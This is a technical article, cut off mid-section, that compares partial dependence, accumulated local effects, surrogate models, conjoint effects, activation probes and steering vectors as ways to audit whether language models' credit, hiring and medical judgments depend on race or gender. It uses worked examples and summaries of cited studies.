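# How language models use sensitive attributes: partial dependence and surrogate models compared with activation probes

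## What does each method explain, and what does it need?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. It can make decisions when given a description of a case and asked for a one-word verdict. Lenders do not commonly score credit this way. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) point out in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* that language models usually do worse than established statistical models on tabular credit data, but extract information from free text well enough to be candidates for part of the job. Anyone who uses them to score credit will want to know whether the verdict depends on a sensitive attribute, which is a personal characteristic, such as race, gender or age, that should usually not affect a decision.

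Researchers look for such dependence in two ways. One is to vary the text, record how the output changes, and summarize the results as an average (partial dependence) or with a simple stand-in model fitted to many inputs and outputs (a surrogate). The other is to record the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, and train a small classifier called a probe to predict the attribute from them. Both methods produce a number labeled "gender" or "race", but the numbers measure different things, so one is not a straightforward check on the other.

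### A loan application in prose

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) used 1,000 applicant profiles from the South German Credit dataset, which has 20 variables per applicant, including credit history, savings, housing, job and length of employment. They rewrote the coded entries in ordinary language and had several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, judge each applicant a "Good" or a "Bad" credit risk. Each profile had three versions, identical except that the gender entry was female, male or unknown.

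The gender entry is a cue, meaning something in the text that signals the sensitive attribute. Subtler cues include a first name, which signals gender and often race, and dialect in a speech transcript, which can signal race. A proxy is an input that is not the sensitive attribute but correlates with it, as a postcode may correlate with race. In the loan profiles, job or housing could be a proxy for gender. Deleting the gender entry leaves the proxies in place, so the verdicts can still correlate with gender. The lender can't simply delete the proxies too, because it is reasonable to ask whether someone has a steady job before lending them money.

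The distinction between a cue and a proxy is not always clear. In another of their tasks, Cyberey and colleagues describe dialect as a proxy for race, although it is included to signal race. It helps to separate the two by role. A researcher deliberately changes a cue to represent the attribute, while a proxy is already in the file and correlates with the attribute.

### From a verdict to an output score

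Researchers analyse a number taken from the model's answer, called the output score, because a "good" or "bad" answer alone can hide an effect. If a change of gender raised the model's probability of answering "bad" from 30% to 45%, the answer would still be "good". Molnar's blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* explains that a language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens (words or fragments of words, about 200,000 of them for GPT-5), so the probability of any chosen token can be the quantity to explain.

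For the loan task Cyberey and colleagues used a normalised probability:

$$s = \frac{P_{\text{Bad}}}{P_{\text{Good}} + P_{\text{Bad}}}$$

If the model gives "Good" a probability of 0.60 and "Bad" 0.20, then s = 0.20/(0.60 + 0.20) = 0.25. The formula ignores the remaining 0.20, which is spread over other tokens. This is harmless when the remainder is small, but probabilities of 0.003 for "Good" and 0.001 for "Bad" would also give 0.25, even though the model would almost always produce another token.

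Tripathy and Buckmann, who study mortgage decisions, preferred a difference of logits. Logits are the raw scores that a model exponentiates and rescales to get probabilities. The two economists blocked every token except "A" for approve and "B" for deny, and subtracted the logit of B from the logit of A. The sign of the result is the decision and its size is the model's confidence. Applied to the loan example, with m as the logit of "Good" minus the logit of "Bad", the two scores carry the same information, because

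$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

The logit and probability scales are not interchangeable in practice, though. Suppose that stating an applicant's gender lowers m by 0.5 for everyone. A borderline applicant with m = 0 goes from a 50% to a 62% score for "bad", while a strong applicant with m = 4 goes from 1.8% to 2.9%. Gender has the same effect on both applicants on the logit scale, but on the probability scale its effect appears confined to borderline cases. Reports of "the effect of gender" can therefore differ only because they use different scales.

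Some closed models provide no token probabilities, or provide them only for the few most likely tokens. A researcher can then run the same prompt several times and average the answers. Cyberey and colleagues did this in a simulated criminal trial, querying each case five times and taking the share of convictions. With five answers, the share can take only six values, and its standard error is √(0.25/5), or about 0.22, for a case on which the model is evenly split. The average therefore becomes informative only over many cases. When the answer is itself a number, it can serve directly as the score. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, asked GPT-4, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Gemini-1.5-Pro for patients' ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. They collected ten answers per patient from each model, and answers to the same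 prompt sometimes differed.

### Layers and activations

Between the text and the score lies a long series of intermediate results. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, as

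$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here h_ℓ is the activations after layer ℓ, and h′ is the running total after the attention term is added. Attention carries information between positions in the text, so the vector at the end of the application can reflect the credit history near the beginning. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms the vector at each position separately. Each layer adds its results to what is already there, so information written early persists unless a later layer cancels it.

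Researchers who study a model's decisions often read the activations at the last token, because the model computes its decision there and those activations can carry information from all the earlier text. Gemma-3-12B-IT, the Google model in Tripathy and Buckmann's main experiments, has 48 layers, so a single application yields 48 vectors at that position, one per layer. Only the last vector feeds the logits directly. A finding about activations therefore applies to a particular layer, and what holds at layer 24 may not hold at layer 46.

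The activations also contain much information that never reaches the answer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which probes recovered sentence structure, facts and even the correct answer when the model gave a wrong one, none of which was contained in the next-token prediction. The activations could likewise contain information about an applicant's gender that never reaches the answer.

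### Three questions about one attribute

Suppose a lender wants to know whether gender matters to the loan model. That could mean any of the following:

1. Does the output score change when the gender cue changes?
2. Do the activations encode gender, in the sense that a classifier can read it from them?
3. Does the model use the gender it encodes, in the sense that changing the encoded gender changes the score?

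Partial dependence and surrogate models describe changes in the score, as does the plain input substitution test, which compares scores for texts that differ only in the cue. Because the model computes its score from its activations, a cue that changes the score must also change the activations in a way the model uses. That change may not represent gender, since a first name can also be rare or suggest an age or a class. An unchanged score is less informative, because the activations could still contain a lot of information about gender or none.

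A probe tests whether a model's activations encode a given property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the method with two functions. The original model f maps a text x to an output, and f_l(x) denotes its activations at layer l. The probe g maps f_l(x) to a property z, here the applicant's gender, and is trained on texts whose z is known. The credit verdict is not used to train or test g. If g performs well, this therefore shows that the activations correlate with gender, but not whether f uses gender to make its own predictions.

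To learn whether the model uses the attribute, a researcher has to change the activations while keeping the text the same. One way is to add a steering vector, a direction in activation space associated with the attribute, and see whether the score changes.

The methods can give different answers about the same model. Tripathy and Buckmann gave Gemma-3-12B-IT 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was associated with Black or White Americans. The model's approval rates and confidence were about the same for both groups, but the distance between the groups' average activations grew from layer to layer until near the end of the network. Comparing averages is simpler than training a probe, but it also helps show whether the activations encode race. When the researchers multiplied the average difference by 5 to 40 and added it to the activations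 in the middle layers, they could reverse nearly all decisions, though only when steering in one of the two directions. This pushed the activations well beyond where a typical change of name would put them, so the experiment is good evidence that the model *can* act on the race it encodes, but weaker evidence that it does so when processing an ordinary application.

### One applicant or all of them

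Local explanations cover a single output, so they suit a rejected applicant who wants to know why the model rated her "bad". A regulator who wants to know whether the model lowers women's ratings in general needs a global explanation, which covers the model's behaviour over a whole population of inputs.

LIME and SHAP, the two best-known local methods, both attribute an output to parts of the input. LIME makes many slightly altered versions of one text, fits a simple model to the resulting outputs, and uses that model to estimate each word's importance. SHAP estimates Shapley values, a measure from cooperative game theory of what each word adds, on average, to different combinations of the other words. An input substitution test on one profile is also local. Partial dependence is global, and so is a surrogate fitted across the full range of applications. An applicant cannot infer much about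 her own case from a global result, because an average effect of zero may hide large effects of opposite sign.

Probing fits awkwardly into this scheme. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, classify it as "global explanation", and Luo and Specia (2024), in *From Understanding to Utilization*, as "global analysis". Both surveys use "global" for accounts of what a model's components or activations encode. Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* uses the word for methods that describe how inputs affect predictions on average, and for Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, a global explanation should hold for all or most of a model's input-output pairs. A probe doesn't explain input-output pairs. It could identify the applicant's gender from the loan model's activations 99 times in 100, which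 is easy when the profile states it, even if the credit score did not change with gender.

### Querying the model or replacing it

Partial dependence and surrogates both work from queries, but they differ considerably. To compute the partial dependence of the loan score on gender, a researcher sets the gender entry to "female" in all 1,000 profiles, runs the model on each and averages the scores, then does the same with "male". The black-box baseline of Cyberey and colleagues amounts to this calculation, though they do not call it partial dependence. For Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model from 2024, the average score for "bad" was 0.69 percentage points lower for women than for men, based entirely on Llama's own scores. Because the researcher changes only the gender entry, the result is causal for the model, though not necessarily for the world, as the textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*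 explains.

A surrogate is a second model that stands in for the language model. Han and colleagues simulated 20,000 patients with 20 risk factors each, turned every patient into a prompt, and fitted a linear regression to the 200,000 answers from each language model. Anyone can inspect the regression's coefficients. Unlike the language model, the regression always returns the same figure for the same inputs. In a companion experiment on kidney function, the surrogates' estimates also varied smoothly, while the language models' own estimates bunched around particular values. A coefficient for race or gender directly describes the regression. How well it also describes the language model depends on fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the language model's.

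The practical requirements follow from what each method examines.

| Method | What it examines | Question it addresses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input substitution test | Output scores for matched texts | Does the score change with the cue? | Queries; texts that differ only in the cue |
| Partial dependence | The model's average output score | Does the score change with the cue, on average? | Queries; a reference set of cases in which the cue can vary |
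| Global surrogate | A simple approximation of the output score | Does the score change with the attribute, as far as fidelity allows? | Queries; the variables of each case in tabular form |
| Probe | Activations, usually at one layer | Do the activations encode the attribute? | The model's weights; texts with known values of the attribute |
| Steering vector | Output scores after a change to the activations | Does the model use what it encodes? | The model's weights; texts that contrast in the attribute |

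A surrogate needs its input in tabular form. Han and colleagues had this because they started from variables and wrote the prose afterwards, and the German loan profiles were originally a table. If the input were a letter in the applicant's own words, someone would first have to choose the variables and code them, and the surrogate could not show the influence of anything the coding missed. A probe can be used with the letter as written, provided that someone knows the applicant's gender. None of the methods requires data on who repaid the loan.

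## How does partial dependence measure the effect of one input?

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced partial dependence to interpret boosted trees, which add together the outputs of many small decision trees and are too large to read. In one example, a model predicted the incomes of 9,409 shopping-mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area from 13 other questionnaire answers. The partial dependence of predicted income on age rose to a peak in the 45–54 bracket and then fell. The same calculation works for any model that returns a score, including a language model.

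### The definition and the calculation

Split the inputs into the one of interest, x_S, and all the others, x_C, and write f(x_S, x_C) for the output score. The partial dependence of the score on x_S, at the value v, is

$$\text{PD}(v) = \mathbb{E}_{X_C}\left[f(v, X_C)\right] = \int f(v, x_C)\, p(x_C)\, dx_C$$

Here p(x_C) is the distribution of the other inputs in the whole population, not just among people for whom x_S equals v. Nobody knows that distribution exactly, so Friedman replaces it with the n cases of a dataset:

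$$\widehat{\text{PD}}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\left(v, x_C^{(i)}\right)$$

Suppose a lender has 1,000 loan applications and wants the partial dependence of the model's score on age. An analyst replaces every applicant's real age with 20, runs the model on all 1,000 applications, and averages the scores. Repeating this for ages 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 gives a curve with six points and takes 6,000 queries in total. For an attribute with a few unordered values, such as gender or race, the analyst plots a bar for each value and usually looks at the difference between two bars.

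If the model is additive, so that f(x_S, x_C) = g(x_S) + h(x_C), the partial dependence at v is g(v) plus the mean of h, so the curve has exactly the shape of g. If f is the product of g and h, the curve is g times the mean of h.

Whether a model is additive can depend on the scale of the score. Suppose stating the applicant's gender lowers the logit difference m by 0.5 for everyone. On the logit scale, the partial dependence effect is a drop of 0.5 for any set of applicants. On the probability scale, it is a drop of 6.7 percentage points for a dataset with equal numbers of borderline applicants (m = 0) and strong ones (m = 4). This is an average, since the probability falls by 12.2 points for the borderline applicants and 1.1 for the strong ones.

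### Two effects that cancel

Suppose a language model screens job applications, and the output score is its probability of recommending an interview. For nursing posts, the score is 0.70 for a woman and 0.50 for a man. For engineering posts, it is 0.50 for a woman and 0.70 for a man.

| | Woman | Man | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, nursing | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Score, engineering | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
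| Partial dependence, 50% nursing | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Partial dependence, 75% nursing | 0.65 | 0.55 | +0.10 |

With equal numbers of applications for the two jobs, PD(woman) is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.60, and PD(man) is also 0.60. An auditor who saw only these two values would conclude that gender makes no difference, although changing the gender moves every score by 0.20. Gender and job *interact*, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other, and here the opposite effects cancel in the average.

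One remedy is to look at the curve for each case before averaging. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, called this curve, f(v, x_C^(i)) as v varies, an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. Partial dependence is the mean of the ICE curves. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome rose by 5 for each unit of one input if a second input was positive, and fell by 5 if it was negative. A boosted-tree model learned this pattern. Its partial dependence curve was nearly flat, while the ICE plot showed one group of rising lines and another of falling lines.

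The same thing can happen with real data. In a model of Boston house prices, the average curve for the age of the homes in a district was largely flat. When Goldstein and colleagues coloured the individual curves by number of rooms, they found that predicted prices tended to rise with age in districts of larger homes and fall in districts of smaller ones. In the hiring example, colouring the curves by job would reveal the interaction. Subtracting each curve's value at a common starting point also helps, because it leaves only the effect of the chosen input. If that input does not interact with any other in the model, all the curves then coincide.

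For a two-valued attribute such as gender in this example, a centred ICE curve is a single number, f(woman, x_C^(i)) − f(man, x_C^(i)), which is the result of an input substitution test on one application. The partial dependence difference is therefore the mean of n substitution tests, and a histogram of the n results can replace an ICE plot. The gap of 0.69 percentage points that Cyberey and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B is such a mean.

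When an ICE plot shows many cases, the lines overlap until they hide the interesting ones, according to *VINE* (2019). Checking n cases and d inputs also means looking at n × d separate curves, so Inouye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Dependence Plots*, wrote a program that searches for the most unusual ones, such as the loan-score curve that departs furthest from a steady rise or fall.

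Language models add another difficulty when the score comes from sampled answers. If each score is the share of "yes" among five answers and the model is evenly split, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 0.32. That is larger than the real effect of 0.20, so a wide spread of individual differences could be entirely noise. Averaging over many applications removes the noise but also hides the interaction. Averaging within each job avoids both problems, but only if the analyst thinks of splitting by job.

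### The choice of reference population

If 75% of the applications are for nursing, PD(woman) becomes 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.65 and PD(man) becomes 0.55. In general, with a share q of nursing applications, the difference is

$$\text{PD}(\text{woman}) - \text{PD}(\text{man}) = 0.20\,(2q - 1)$$

The measured effect of gender ranges from −0.20 to +0.20 depending on the applications, without any change in the model. A hospital group that receives mostly nursing applications would find that the model favours women, while an engineering firm would find that it favours men, and both would be right about their own applicants. A figure for the effect of gender in a language model is therefore incomplete without a description of the cases used to calculate it.

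For the models that partial dependence was designed for, the training data are the natural reference set. A language model's training data are text, not a table of applications, so the auditor has to choose a reference set. The sensible choice is a sample of the cases the model is intended for. Public datasets are convenient, but the applicants in a German credit file may differ greatly from those at another bank. If they do, the average effect will also differ wherever the attribute interacts with other inputs.

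### Correlated inputs and cases that hardly occur

Partial dependence pairs every value of the chosen input with every applicant's other inputs, as if the two were independent. When they are correlated, many of the resulting combinations rarely occur in practice. For example, setting the age to 25 in all 1,000 loan applications produces some 25-year-olds who have spent thirty years with the same employer. A language model will still return a score for them, but it might lower the score because the file looks mistaken or fraudulent. The average would then include a penalty for inconsistency that could be mistaken for an effect of youth. The same problem arises for gender when a man's file mentions maternity leave. How often such contradictions occur depends on which cue the researcher varies.

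*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) demonstrates the problem with 200 points scattered closely around the line x₂ = x₁. The outcome was y = x₁ + x₂², and the model was a decision tree with 100 leaves. Computing the partial dependence at x₁ = 0.2 requires the tree's predictions at points such as (0.2, 0.9), where there are no data and the output depends on where the nearest splits happened to fall. The curve was much too high at x₁ = 0.2. Apley then trained a neural network on each of 50 noisy datasets of the same kind, and on many of them the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

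Apley judged the curves against the process that generated the data. An audit of a language model studies the model itself, and every score in the average is one that the model really gives. The objection still applies in part, because the model's scores for near-impossible applicants count as much as its scores for ordinary ones. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) examines how such cases can also be used to manipulate the plots deliberately.

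#### Marginal plots

One way to avoid strange cases is to average only over people who actually have the value in question:

$$\text{M}(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(v, X_C) \mid X_S = v\right]$$

The resulting graph is usually called a marginal plot. For gender, M(woman) is the model's average score for the women in the dataset. This requires no extrapolation, but the comparison now also reflects everything correlated with gender.

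Suppose a second screening model ignores gender and gives every nursing application 0.60 and every engineering application 0.40. Suppose 90% of the women and 10% of the men apply for nursing. The marginal averages are 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.58 for women and 0.42 for men. The gap of 0.16 comes entirely from the jobs they apply for, and partial dependence correctly gives no difference. Statisticians call this error in the marginal averages omitted-variable bias, and Friedman warned in 2001 that a conditional average mixes a model's dependence on an input with the associations between inputs. Using the marginal averages is an error only if the question is how the model responds to the gender cue. An employer who wants to know whether the scores favour women as a group should look at the 0.16 gap.

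#### Accumulated local effects

Apley's own proposal, later published with Jingyu Zhu, was accumulated local effects (ALE), which stay near realistic cases without picking up the omitted variable. For age, the analyst divides the range into narrow intervals. For each applicant aged between 30 and 32, say, the analyst queries the model once with the age set to 30 and once with it set to 32, and averages the changes in the score. Adding up these average changes from the youngest interval to the one containing v gives the curve:

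$$\widehat{\text{ALE}}(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(v)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\, x_S^{(i)} \in (z_{k-1}, z_k]} \left[f\left(z_k, x_C^{(i)}\right) - f\left(z_{k-1}, x_C^{(i)}\right)\right] - \text{constant}$$

The z's are the edges of the intervals, n_k is the number of applicants in interval k, k(v) is the interval that contains v, and the constant centres the curve on zero. The method changes no applicant's age by more than the width of an interval, so it never pairs an age of 25 with thirty years of service. Each difference compares two versions of the same application, so anything that affects both equally cancels. For the function x₁ + x₂², each difference is (z_k + x₂²) − (z_{k−1} + x₂²) = z_k − z_{k−1}, and the sum gives the correct straight line. A marginal plot would give approximately x₁ + x₁², because x₂ is nearly equal to x₁ in these data.

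For numerical inputs, ALE also needs only two queries per case, however many intervals there are. A curve for 1,000 applications with 50 points takes 2,000 queries, compared with 50,000 for partial dependence. But ALE's estimates are noisier when the scores come from sampled answers. Suppose again that a single difference has a standard error of 0.32. The partial dependence difference between the youngest and oldest ages averages 1,000 of these, so its error is 0.01. With 50 intervals, ALE has only 20 applicants in each, so every step has an error of about 0.07, and the sum of 50 steps has an error of about 0.50. Five wide intervals would reduce it to 0.05 but move applicants further from their real ages. Fritz, in *ALE Intervals, Piece-Wise Constant Models and Categorical Features*, also treats the choice of intervals as crucial, even without this noise.

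Statisticians disagree about whether to prefer partial dependence or accumulated local effects (ALE). The textbook chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* warns that a partial dependence plot "cannot be trusted" when inputs are correlated. In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) chose ALE for education data because family background, earlier achievement and school context are rarely independent. But *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* cites Ulrike Grömping's argument that partial dependence is conceptually sounder.

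Partial dependence and ALE can give different curves when inputs are correlated. For example, if f = x₁x₂ and both inputs are standard normal with correlation ρ, the partial dependence on x₁ is zero everywhere, while the ALE curve is ρ(x₁² − 1). Apley doubts that either curve means much on its own when the interaction is so strong, and calls the debate "largely academic". In practice, correlation does not always make the curves differ. In a model of 1994 US census incomes for 30,162 people, Apley found them nearly identical for age, education and hours worked.

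ALE is a poor fit for race because it adds up steps between neighbouring values, and racial groups have no natural order. R Documentation's *order_levels* describes a routine that can impose one. It measures how similar the groups are on the other inputs, then uses multidimensional scaling to place the groups along a single line based on their pairwise distances. The documentation presents the resulting order as only "one possibility".

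The order of the groups can change the ALE estimate. If the software orders three groups as A, B, C, the difference between A and C is the average change from A to B among applicants in A and B, plus the average change from B to C among applicants in B and C. If the order is A, C, B, the difference is the average change from A to C among applicants in A and C. The two results agree when race has the same effect on everyone, but may differ when race interacts with other inputs. Adding a variable to the dataset could also reorder the groups. With partial dependence, an analyst can compare any two groups directly. This problem doesn't arise for an attribute with only two values, because there is a single step and every applicant is in one of its two groups, so ALE averages the same differences as partial dependence.

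### An effect on the output and an effect in the world

Partial dependence is causal for the model's output, but it is tempting to go further and read a curve for age as the effect of growing older on a person's income or creditworthiness. Zhao and Hastie, in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, worked out when that is legitimate. They noticed that Friedman's formula is the same as the back-door adjustment, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl derived for estimating causal effects from observational data:

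$$\mathbb{E}[Y(v)] = \int \mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid x_S = v, x_C\right] p(x_C)\, dx_C$$

Y is the real outcome, such as whether a borrower repays, and Y(v) is the value it would take if someone set x_S to v. Replacing the conditional expectation with the model f gives partial dependence. The curve therefore estimates the real effect of x_S on Y if f predicts Y well and the other inputs satisfy the back-door criterion. This criterion requires that the other inputs account for the common causes of x_S and Y, and that none of them is a consequence of x_S.

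A language model that judges loan applications is unlikely to meet either condition for gender. Its developers trained it mainly to predict text and follow instructions, not to match repayment records, so its score may be far from the true probability of default. Gender is also determined before nearly everything else in the file and may have influenced the applicant's job, savings and housing. So Llama's slightly lower "bad" scores for women are not evidence that women are better borrowers.

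### Letting the attribute act through other inputs

Holding everything else fixed also limits what partial dependence can reveal about the model. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, proposed an alternative in which the other inputs change as they would in the world. The user has to supply an explanatory causal model, a set of equations for how the inputs affect one another. Their example links parental income P, school funding F and a graduate's starting salary S:

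$$F = 2P^3 + \text{noise}, \qquad S = F - P^2 + \text{noise}$$

Suppose a predictive model has learned the salary equation perfectly, so that f(P, F) = F − P². For a graduate with P = 0.5 and F = 0.45, it predicts a salary of 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20, in arbitrary units. What would the predicted salary be if P were 1?

When parental income P rises from 0.5 to 1, an ICE curve keeps this graduate's funding at 0.45 and gives a predicted salary of 0.45 − 1 = −0.55. A *total dependence* plot first calculates the new funding. The funding equation predicts 0.25 at P = 0.5, so the graduate's noise term is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20. At P = 1, funding becomes 2 + 0.20 = 2.20, and the predicted salary is 2.20 − 1 = 1.20. Higher parental income therefore lowers the prediction if funding is held fixed and raises it if funding changes with income. To isolate the indirect effect, a *natural indirect dependence* plot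 changes funding to 2.20 but keeps the model's income input at P = 0.5, which gives 1.95.

Loftus and colleagues proved that partial dependence is the *natural direct* member of this family, meaning that it measures an input's effect on the score with every indirect path blocked. Discrimination law makes a corresponding distinction. European law, for example, prohibits both direct discrimination and indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral criterion puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. *Model-agnostic explanations and their limitations*, a set of slides from a talk by Loftus, Bynum and colleagues, states that partial dependence detects only direct discrimination and is always zero if the model does not take the attribute as an input.

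The screening model that ignores gender, for example, has a partial dependence on gender of zero. If gender accounts for the whole difference in the jobs that people apply for, the model's total dependence on gender is 0.16, the same as the gap in the marginal plot. If gender accounts for only half of that difference, the total dependence is 0.08, but the marginal gap is still 0.16 because it also includes the effects of the other causes.

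Someone has to decide how much of the difference gender explains, and this can't be determined from the applications alone. Loftus and colleagues suggest plotting the range of results under several candidate causal models, and argue that any causal explanation requires causal assumptions. With a language model, each recomputed set of inputs also has to be turned into a new text.

### Conjoint experiments

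Social scientists use a closely related quantity in conjoint experiments. Respondents see profiles, of job applicants or political candidates for instance, whose attributes the researcher has drawn at random, and they choose between the profiles or rate them. The usual summary is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Jens Hainmueller and co-authors introduced in 2014. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, define the effect of a level ℓ of attribute j, compared with a reference level ℓ₀, as

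$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_{A_{-j} \sim \pi}\left[\bar{Y}(\ell, A_{-j}) - \bar{Y}(\ell_0, A_{-j})\right]$$

Ȳ is the average response to a profile, A₋ⱼ stands for all the other attributes, and π is the distribution from which the researcher draws them. If a language model takes the place of the respondents, Ȳ becomes the output score f, and splitting the expectation gives

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[f(\ell, A_{-j})\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[f(\ell_0, A_{-j})\right] = \text{PD}(\ell) - \text{PD}(\ell_0)$$

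The AMCE is therefore the difference between two partial dependences, with the other attributes averaged over the distribution the experimenter used to randomise them. When respondents choose between two profiles, the average also covers the attributes of the competing profile.

The estimation differs, however, because partial dependence runs every application in both versions, while a conjoint experiment can show each profile in only one. The researcher then subtracts the average response to male profiles from the average response to female ones. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) calls these averages marginal means. Subtracting them would give a biased answer in ordinary data, as the marginal plot did, but it works here because the researcher draws the attributes independently. Male and female profiles therefore have the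 same mix of jobs on average, and M(v) equals PD(v). A linear regression of the response on indicators for the attribute levels estimates the same difference.

Drawing attributes independently removes the correlation between them but does not make the profiles realistic. An experimenter who randomises age and years of service separately will also create 25-year-olds with thirty years in the job. The AMCE depends on how the experimenter draws the profiles, just as partial dependence depends on the dataset. In the nursing and engineering example, the AMCE of gender is zero if the two jobs are equally likely and 0.10 if three-quarters of the profiles are for nursing. A conditional AMCE averages only over profiles that share a chosen attribute, and here it is +0.20 for nursing and −0.20 for engineering.

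Hung and colleagues ran such experiments with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.2 (3B), Llama 3.3 (70B) and Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of the human participants of six published studies. The models sometimes reproduced the direction of the human effects but did poorly on their size, and the estimates varied between models. An AMCE for gender or race measured on one language model is therefore a poor guide to how human evaluators, or a different model, would respond to the same profiles.

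## How can race or gender in a text be varied as an input?

A table of loan applications has a gender column that an analyst can set to a chosen value. A cover letter has only words from which a reader might infer the writer's gender. The analyst therefore has to choose an editing procedure, t, which takes a text x and a value a and returns a version of the text that signals a. The partial dependence estimate becomes

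$$\widehat{\text{PD}}_t(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\left(t(x^{(i)}, a)\right)$$

Researchers mostly vary race or gender in a text by filling gaps in templates, swapping names or pronouns, stating the attribute explicitly, changing the dialect, or having a language model rewrite the text. Each procedure changes something besides the attribute, so two procedures for the same attribute can give different results.

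### Templates, names and pronouns

A template keeps the wording constant and leaves a gap for a cue to race or gender, such as a name. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) wrote 48 short profiles of job candidates, borrowers and emergency patients. They excluded pronouns, ages, locations and any school or employer that might signal a group, then searched the drafts for any they had missed, so that the name they put in the gap was the only demographic signal.

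Profiles of 40 to 75 words contain much less detail than real applications, and this can affect the result. *What's in a Name?* (2024) varied the amount of context, on the assumption that a model relies more on stereotypes when it has little other information. For example, some prompts included the make, model and year of a bicycle for sale, or its estimated value. Morla and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions to avoid bias reduced hiring disparities in bare prompts but stopped working once the prompts contained realistic detail.

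Names are a popular cue because of a 2004 field experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, in which US employers called back applicants with White-sounding names more often than applicants with Black-sounding names and otherwise identical résumés. But a name signals more than race. The lists in Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, illustrate this. ("Probing" here means testing with prompts, not reading activations.) One list of strongly Black-associated first names includes Mamadou and Fatou, which are common in West Africa, as well as Tyquan and Lakendra. The matching White list includes Yitzchok, Niamh and Kacper. Another list of Black women's names includes Bessie, Hattie and Minnie, which suggest an older generation. Swapping one list for another can therefore change the person's apparent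 origin, religion or age.

Class is even harder to separate from race. When Morla and colleagues checked how the names they used were perceived, the intended race was almost always clear, but perceived social status varied with race. They conclude that any disparity they measure is a response to everything the name suggests. Even if a model clearly associates a name with status, that does not establish that the association affects its decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a model that links a surname to an elite university will not necessarily favour people with that surname.

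Name-based audits have also produced different results about who benefits. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a 750,000-prompt audit in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured White women's names. Morla and colleagues tested three Claude models and a Llama model, and found a group effect in some of the hiring tests after correcting for multiple comparisons. White men's names scored lowest in all of those tests, but the highest and lowest group averages differed by only 1.4 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale.

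To vary gender, an analyst can also swap pronouns, turning "she led her team" into "he led his team". Pronouns carry less information about class or age than names do, but other details in the text may still indicate gender. A résumé may mention a women's college or a netball team, and *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites work on nine open-weight models in which demographic identity leaked from the prose of de-identified résumés. If these cues contradict the new pronouns, the swap may have little effect, or the score may reflect the contradiction.

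### Stated attributes and markedness

Stating the attribute avoids the ambiguity of names. Cyberey and colleagues did this with the gender entry in their loan profiles. In ordinary prose, however, stating it can be unusual. American writers often mention that someone is Black or female, but tend not to mention that someone is White or male. Linguists call the named groups *marked* and the default group *unmarked*. "A White cartoonist" is therefore a more unusual phrase than "a Black cartoonist", which may affect the score.

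Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, found a pattern that could have this cause. They filled three sets of templates with adjectives for six racial groups. Ten models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families, which the researchers had fine-tuned for the task, then labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. For each group g, they calculated

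$$\text{gap}(g) = \text{FPR}(g) - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{g'} \text{FPR}(g')$$

FPR is the false positive rate. For negative labels, it is the share of positive or neutral sentences that the model wrongly labels negative.

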